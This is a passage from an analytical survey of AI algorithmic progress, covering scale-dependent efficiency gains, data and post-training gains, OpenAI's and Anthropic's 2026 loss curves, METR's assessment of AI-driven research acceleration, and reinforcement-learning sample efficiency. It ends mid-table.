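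Gains can also shrink with scale. The speedrun's gains shrank when Keller Jordan applied its methods to a larger model. Some of the contestants' tricks, such as specific learning-rate adjustments, may work only at one model size.

### Sanderson's test at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help most at large scale. Drawing mostly on the papers that introduced the methods, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, which they called compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they called compute-independent.

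They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time to a baseline:

| Method | Classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
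| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues say these results support their classification, but the evidence is weak. The two compute-dependent methods were less harmful in the larger model but still didn't help. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half. The experiment used only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it cannot show whether either trend continues.

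The test is also poorly suited to the two dependent methods. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, so its main benefit would not appear in training loss at any size. Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process very long texts. The experiment did not include the Transformer or mixture-of-experts, which have the largest estimated gains.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. By the paper's definition, a method that reaches a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1×. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both below the baseline's 3.542, yet the paper lists gains below 1× for both.

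Josephson (2025), who was on the team, acknowledges in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that it based its classifications on a mixture of these results and published literature rather than on tests at many scales. He also concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The team's own figures for the Transformer suggest otherwise. The original base model beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for that system, a 23× gain at a scale that is tiny by current standards. An innovation can therefore show a clear benefit in a small experiment even if it becomes more valuable with scale.

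### Ho's reply

Anson Ho, first author of the statistical study behind the 22,000× figure, replied to the ablation results in an Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026. He accepts that his study assumed that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, and that much of the progress it measured may come from scaling up a few innovations. This would help explain why efficiency seems to have improved so much while designs have changed fairly little. Ho roughly guesses that software progress is currently 10× a year. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a million-fold gain, which seems far too large for the visible differences between the two designs.

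But Ho doubts that scale dependence is the whole explanation. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to frontier models means extrapolating over five or more orders of magnitude, and the slopes might change over that range. The ablations also do not test post-training or better data. Ho notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent gains.

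He also sees no clean way to compare the reconstruction with his earlier estimate, because they measure somewhat different things. The regression used many Transformers of different sizes from different years. If later Transformers had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should in principle have shown no progress after 2018, however large the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs had become. In practice, compute rose over time in the data, so the estimate of progress from better methods could have included some of the benefit of scale, though how much is unknown.

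### Byrnes's account of the training gains

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the scale-dependence argument and tries to list what else has made training more efficient. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, other than the Transformer and the correction to the Kaplan rule, have produced a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 1.3× a year. He attributes up to 3× to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× to the other components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and about 2× to methods they did not study.

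One commenter thought this left out too much, and listed many methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested but that recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use, including a version of the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that these methods fall outside the study, which covers innovations only up to mid-2023. That answers the criticism of the paper, but Byrnes's estimate runs to 2026. He raised it from 3–5× to 10× after receiving such comments.

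Byrnes puts engineering improvements in a separate category because they have a ceiling. Engineers can bring a badly organized training run much closer to a chip's maximum speed, but not beyond it. The same commenter's figures suggest that large training runs achieved 30% of the chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and 38% to 43% in 2024. Much of the engineering work keeps this share from falling as developers connect more chips. Suppose a company expands its cluster, the share drops from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting the recovery as a 1.5× efficiency gain, on top of the full increase in chips, would count the same improvement twice.

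As a rough check, Byrnes divided the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 into four parts:

| Source of saving | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

Byrnes offers this only as one plausible division and says he did not check it in detail. Gundlach's estimate of a tenfold fall in the price of computing would leave less for the other three. If the split is roughly right, learning algorithms improved by only about 1.3× a year at this scale, and the largest saving came from training data, which none of these ablations varied.

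## How much of the gain comes from better data and post-training

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include all gains that extra compute does not explain, including those from better training text and, in some studies, post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data and algorithms as separate drivers of progress, but few studies measure them separately.

### The argument that it is mostly data

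The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical and attributes almost all the difference in performance to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on a lot of synthetic text (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in benchmarks. But Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and training on more text takes more compute, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the data.

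Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written examples and labels to AI developers, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year. That shows how much developers value such data, but not how much compute it saves them. He expects Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that no benchmark tests. If he is right, part of the measured gain comes from developers focusing on the skills that benchmarks test.

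Millidge bases these claims on his experience in the field and presents no measurements. To test them, he suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design once each on 2022 data and once each on 2025 data, with the same compute every time.

Even that experiment might not yield a single figure for data's share of the gain. If the new algorithm makes better use of the new data, each one's share depends on which is added first, as with the image classifiers that Erdil and Besiroglu compared. The two categories also overlap because better algorithms produce some of the better data. Developers use software to select web pages and models to write synthetic text.

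### Why loss cannot settle the question

Some readers thought the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues supported Millidge, because the tested innovations did not account for the whole 22,000-fold gain. A co-author replied that the paper does not claim that data fills the gap or explains the broader improvement in what models can do. The paper measures improvements in loss, and researchers don't understand well how loss relates to performance on practical tasks.

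The gap doesn't put an upper limit on the contribution of data either, because the 22,000-fold estimate is also based on loss. Training on worked mathematics problems might greatly raise a model's mathematics score but hardly change its loss on Wikipedia articles.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks better data accounts for most software progress, but he isn't sure the numbers support this. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on a stronger model's outputs and still found very fast progress. Ho's own regression attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, which fits his view. He considers this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to more efficient use of parameters. A better algorithm can also learn more from the same text, so a gain in data efficiency does not show that the text improved.

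### Experiments that change only the training set

Researchers can measure the effect of data directly by training the same model on different texts. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues did this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their baseline was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite some of these pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers, and write new textbook-style chapters.

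| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rewritten, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| All rewritten | No faster |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Higher loss |
| All textbook-style | Much higher loss |

A saving of 5× to 10× from the training text alone is larger than any single gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured among the components of a small Transformer. The saving doesn't seem to come simply from the training text resembling the test text. The plain web text matched the test sets most closely in word statistics, yet it did not give the lowest loss.

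The saving would probably be smaller for a developer who already filters web text carefully, as most now do. The estimate also leaves out the compute used to write the synthetic text. By the 2N shortcut, the 7-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token, while training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token takes 6 × 10⁹. If a third of the tokens are synthetic and the developer uses each one once, writing them adds 78% to the training compute. A saving of 5× to 10× then falls to about 3× to 6×. The extra compute matters less for larger models, or when developers reuse the text, but Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a smaller share of synthetic text.

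Better data also raises benchmark scores. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that models train up to 7.7 times faster on its synthetic dataset than on open web text. Its lead over Nemotron-Synth, the strongest synthetic dataset in the comparison, was smaller. Averaged over 14 tasks, models trained on BeyondWeb with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points higher, respectively, than those trained on Nemotron-Synth.

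A commenter on Byrnes's article made a less controlled comparison. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth as much compute as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two open model families from 2023, to reach the same HellaSwag scores. Gopher's split between parameters and training text was less efficient, and the commenter found no published algorithm that would explain its advantage. Byrnes thought this suggested that data made the difference, since the better model was also the older one. But DeepMind may also have had unpublished methods, so the comparison doesn't establish that data was the cause.

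Some apparent gains from synthetic data disappear when researchers hold compute fixed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested a method of training a model first on artificial material, such as code or sequences of matching brackets, and then on ordinary text. Adding this stage to a fixed amount of ordinary text could improve the model. But when total compute was the same, the extra stage never beat training only on ordinary text, even if that meant repeating the text, though a few benchmark scores improved at the smallest compute budget.

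### Fine-tuning, tools and prompting

Post-training techniques are harder to compare because each tends to help with different tasks. To put them on one scale, Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for small models that used a technique and outperformed larger models without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

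Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain was at least 20×. Toolformer could also use a translation system but did not get significantly better at translation, so the gain there was about 1×.

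| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of pretraining compute | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26× on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | About 5× on science tests, over 67× on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
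| Fine-tuning on human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in this 2023 survey gave gains above 5×, and many gave more than 20×. These figures predate reasoning models and describe performance on selected tests. The 3,900× figure for InstructGPT is especially generous, because OpenAI trained the model to produce answers that people prefer and then measured how often people preferred them. A figure can also be high because extra pretraining hardly helps with a task, even if the technique itself doesn't help much.

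The largest figures come from extrapolation. The smallest Minerva model, with 8 billion parameters, beat a 540-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned in the same way on the MATH benchmark, which supports a gain of more than 67×. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a line relating the score to the logarithm of compute, which gave an estimate of 1,700×. When Minerva generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the same method gave 1.2 million×. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

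### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the same idea to OpenAI's o1 and its successors. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely basis for o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times what GPT-4o actually used. Across three science and mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

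Part of the gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which helps to separate this effect from that of training. Epoch AI compared both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would combine a roughly threefold gain from each. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding reasoning training to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

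A broader measure suggests a larger gain. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If each tenfold increase in compute adds nine points, the 22-point difference is equivalent to nearly 300 times the compute. The nine-point figure is an uncertain estimate from Meta's LLaMA models, and the 22-point difference includes the benefit of longer thinking.

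Reasoning training helps much more with some tasks than others. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models gained little at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken, perhaps because developers put less effort into training for those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Progress on other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, but developers were also using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

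These figures describe a one-time change of method, so none of them is a yearly rate. According to Ho, Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training, without explaining how it got the number. Ho's own guess for all software progress, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Too few companies publish their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

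Post-training compute is also becoming too large to ignore. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Counting only the pretraining compute of such a model would overstate its efficiency.

### Whether a new ability is an efficiency gain

The same technique can appear to give no gain or a very large one, depending on the measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. By that measure, reasoning training has a gain of 1×, or no improvement.

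Byrnes says that the gains from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can't really be quantified as efficiency. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a small model with these improvements can match a much larger one without them. That argument is sound when the larger model exists and reaches the same score, but it doesn't apply when no model can reach that score without the improvements.

Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connects GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. When asked to synthesize ibuprofen, it can search the web, plan the procedure and write code for a robot that handles liquids. A language model without that equipment cannot make ibuprofen however much compute its developer uses for pretraining, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many techniques of this kind. A researcher could give both models the same robot, but would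 then be measuring the benefit of the planning software rather than the robot.

In other cases the formula gives an amount of compute that nobody could use. Suppose a technique has a gain of 1.2 million× on a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching it by pretraining alone would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that means training a model with 100 trillion parameters on 2 quadrillion tokens of text, about 1,400 times as much as Chinchilla used. Epoch AI calls the compute implied by very large gains "purely fictional", because there isn't enough text for such a run. Developers could add synthetic text, but that would probably change the relationship between compute and performance that the estimate depends on.

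The disagreement is partly about what post-training does. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, a larger pretrained model might eventually show the same ability without the extra training, and an efficiency factor would at least be meaningful. Most fine-tuning takes little compute, which fits this view. Gundlach's co-author instead thinks that many specific changes have produced many specific new abilities, and that it is hard to count them all in the same units.

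A factor based on two trained models, such as the 26× for choosing among 100 solutions, describes training compute that a developer could have saved. If the factor is instead extrapolated far beyond any possible training run, it mainly shows that the old method could not do the task.

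## Loss curves and other records from inside AI companies

Outside researchers usually have to estimate how much compute a company used and judge its progress from benchmark scores. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published previously internal records of their models' pretraining loss over several years, and Anthropic let METR examine internal data about the pace of its research.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

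On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased internal model reached 0.732. If OpenAI measures loss per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 48% for the internal model.

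Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the curve as evidence against the view that pretraining has stopped improving.

Two days after OpenAI's release, METR published an analysis of the curve, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish report on METR's work, *METR föreslår förklaring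 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The speed-up depends heavily on the earlier period chosen for comparison:

| Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 |
| METR's fit, 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 |
| METR's fit, since February 2026 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.041 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's release dates, which are a year apart. METR's earlier line is an average of this quick fall and a long flat stretch. The recent rate is seven times the average, but only about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

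### Anthropic's loss and the problem of units

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with a loss curve for Claude. Loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, and 0.225 for an internal model. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 notes that the chart includes internal models from August, September and November 2026 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

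Anthropic's loss figures are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models predict text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own test data and units. The difference in units alone could explain the gap. If tokens average 3.2 characters, a loss of 0.76 per token equals a loss of 0.24 per character.

According to Kaplan, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because a better model lowers the loss less on text that earlier models already predicted almost as well as possible.

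METR added a comparison to its analysis after Anthropic's release. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Why a falling loss is not yet an efficiency gain

A company can lower its loss with better methods or by training a larger model on more text. To separate the two, researchers need to know how much compute each model used, which neither company published. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but researchers can't tell from an upper limit for a group of models how compute changed from one to the next.

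In OpenAI's figures, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761. Under the simple scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has an exponent of 0.05, that fall is equivalent to using 36 times as much effective compute. The table below divides this growth between physical compute and methods under different assumptions.

| Assumed exponent | Growth in effective compute, GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Gain from methods if physical compute grew 3× | Gain from methods if physical compute grew 30× |
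|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 390× | 130× | 13× |
| 0.05 | 36× | 12× | 1.2× |
| 0.07 | 13× | 4.3× | 0.4× |

The two losses are therefore compatible both with methods that got worse and with an efficiency gain of 130×, or 3.8× a year over the 44 months between the models. The true exponent could also lie outside this range, because Kaplan and colleagues measured theirs on web text and OpenAI tested its models on code.

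A flat loss curve can also hide efficiency gains. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as the older GPT-4.5. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with a fifth of the compute, its methods became five times as efficient, but if it used the same amount, they did not improve by this measure. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI and Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the compute used to reach each loss. They would also need to report these figures for a few models of different sizes trained with the same methods, so that others could measure the exponent on the same test data.

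### Explanations for OpenAI's 2026 acceleration

The most consequential explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do much of it. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. Mowshowitz considers the curve further evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

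An alternative is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then applied several years of improvements at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment thread, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw also says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so it had room to train larger models once it fixed the problem.

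OpenAI plausibly had time for another training run, or for several that overlapped, between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. gw estimates that five to six months separated the two, and outsiders usually put the length of the largest runs at three to four months. OpenAI's loss has fallen by an average of 0.041 a year since GPT-4, about half the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the decline over the whole period has not been unusually fast.

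Anthropic had no comparable stall, and its loss curve accelerated less than OpenAI's. This suggests that a backlog explains part of OpenAI's acceleration. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. Better research or larger training runs could be the reason.

The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From the internal model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach that level in 2.5 to 4 months at the recent rate, or 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier rate. If a backlog caused the acceleration, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements.

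The acceleration might also be partly a measurement artefact, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord raised about the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. The test consists entirely of code, so a company that trains on more code could lower the loss without improving its models' predictions of other text.

Another concern is that OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Tokens that contain more text are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more text into each token and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 under the old tokenizer, well below GPT-4's 0.91. The tokenizer change would then partly explain the flat stretch, and the speed-up would be between four and five times instead of seven. But a change in 2024 cannot explain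 why the loss began to fall faster in 2026.

### What loss leaves out

To illustrate how much reinforcement learning adds that loss misses, Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
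| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's own account is consistent with this. Pachocki says writing out intermediate reasoning steps does not lower the loss. In his view, loss measures the quality of the base model that post-training starts from. The table shows that developers can raise scores substantially before they need a better base model.

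Researchers also can't tell in advance from a model's loss what it will be able to do. Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, but he could match the loss to the ability only afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The two measures also differ for 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching acceleration. METR's own capability index, which accompanies *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), doesn't show one either.

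METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, according to Techkoll. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that better use of them can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes. OpenAI may have relied more on this ability in some years and more on pretraining in others. For example, better reasoning might add 12 points and pretraining 3 in one year, then the reverse in the next. The index would rise by 15 points in both years, but the loss curve would bend sharply.

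This is a hypothesis from an informal research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. Researchers could test it by giving models tasks they must answer without writing out any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, the scores of OpenAI's models on those tasks should have accelerated in 2026 along with the fall in loss.

### The dispute over loss as a limit

Pachocki published the curve to support his proposal that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for these limits than compute, since much of the recent acceleration appears to come from greater compute efficiency. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would be further below a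 compute limit, but no further below a loss limit.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the number through choices about training and test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

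The second drawback would matter much more under a binding limit on loss than it does for research. A company could save some of its text for a later stage of training, so that the base model's loss stays above the limit but the finished model is just as capable. Companies have little reason to do this while they use loss only to track their own progress.

Third, Anthropic also warns, as Lorica notes, that companies held back by a pretraining limit could use the time to find better ways to train. They could then improve rapidly once the limit moved, much as gw thinks OpenAI did after its own delay.

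Anthropic instead proposes to track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters for safety, but they are harder to calculate consistently than the loss on a fixed dataset. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About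 Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which METR estimates has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

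Other reasonable choices in the analysis give a speed-up of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Readers cannot check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it.

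### What a doubling would mean for efficiency

If physical compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that gains from better methods would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Suppose physical compute and methods each contribute a factor of four a year, so effective compute grows 16-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 16², or 256-fold, a year. If physical compute still grows fourfold, methods have to supply the remaining factor of 64. Since 64 is 4³, methods would be improving three times as fast as before. If physical compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, methods would be improving 2.5 times as fast as before.

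A yearly factor of 64 would exceed even MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress. But it depends on the assumed starting rates and on the assumption that the capability index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. It also counts reinforcement learning and better use of output tokens as improvements in methods, so it does not measure how fast the compute needed for a given pretraining loss is falling.

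### The objection that reinforcement learning arrived late

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic's index may have accelerated simply because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. According to nostalgebraist, the near-doubling of frontier progress on Epoch AI's index in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's index growth roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company would then have sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the frontier as a whole to have sped up twice.

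Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025 support the first half of this argument. OpenAI's score rose by about 4.5 points a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and by about 15 a year between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose by 11.5 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 12.3 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. The uncertainty is large, since the interval for Claude 2 alone covers almost 20 points, but the scores show no sign that Anthropic sped up in 2024 as OpenAI did.

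The second half is weaker. By February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic was already raising scores without lowering the loss. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Reinforcement learning has almost no effect on loss, so pretraining must have changed, through better methods or larger runs.

Model size may account for part of the rise in the index too. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger model family, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with faster growth. There are too few models since October 2025 to tell a jump from a lasting change in the rate using the published scores.

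METR's conclusion is compatible with some of these objections. METR says that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to what is sustaining the faster pace now. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that the speed-up remains even if one doubts AI's role in it. If researchers were not doing much more work, each unit of their work must have produced more progress than before, as it did when reinforcement learning opened a new way to improve models.

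## How much experience reinforcement learning needs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting, and experience can be scarcer than computing power. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, such as points in a game, which it uses to improve later choices. Each such cycle is called an environment step. Researchers measure sample efficiency in these steps, so an agent that reaches the same score in half as many steps as another is twice as efficient.

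Steps in a simulator cost very little. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) cites a system that generated a billion frames of a simulated world for $25. Real robots are slow, fragile and expensive to run, so an agent that needs years of practice is of little use to a robotics company unless it can practise in an accurate simulation.

### The trend in published learning curves

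Dorner knew of no earlier systematic study of progress in sample efficiency. His study uses learning curves from published papers, which plot an agent's score against the number of frames it has trained on. For Atari video games, one target was the median score of DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent, across 57 games. Dorner used each later curve to find how many frames the agent needed to match that score. He then took the lowest number so far at each publication date and fitted an exponential trend to these values. Papers that set no record still count as data points, so long periods without a new record lower the estimated rate of progress.

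Dorner did the same for simulated robots, some of which receive their exact positions and speeds while others have to work from images:

| Task | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
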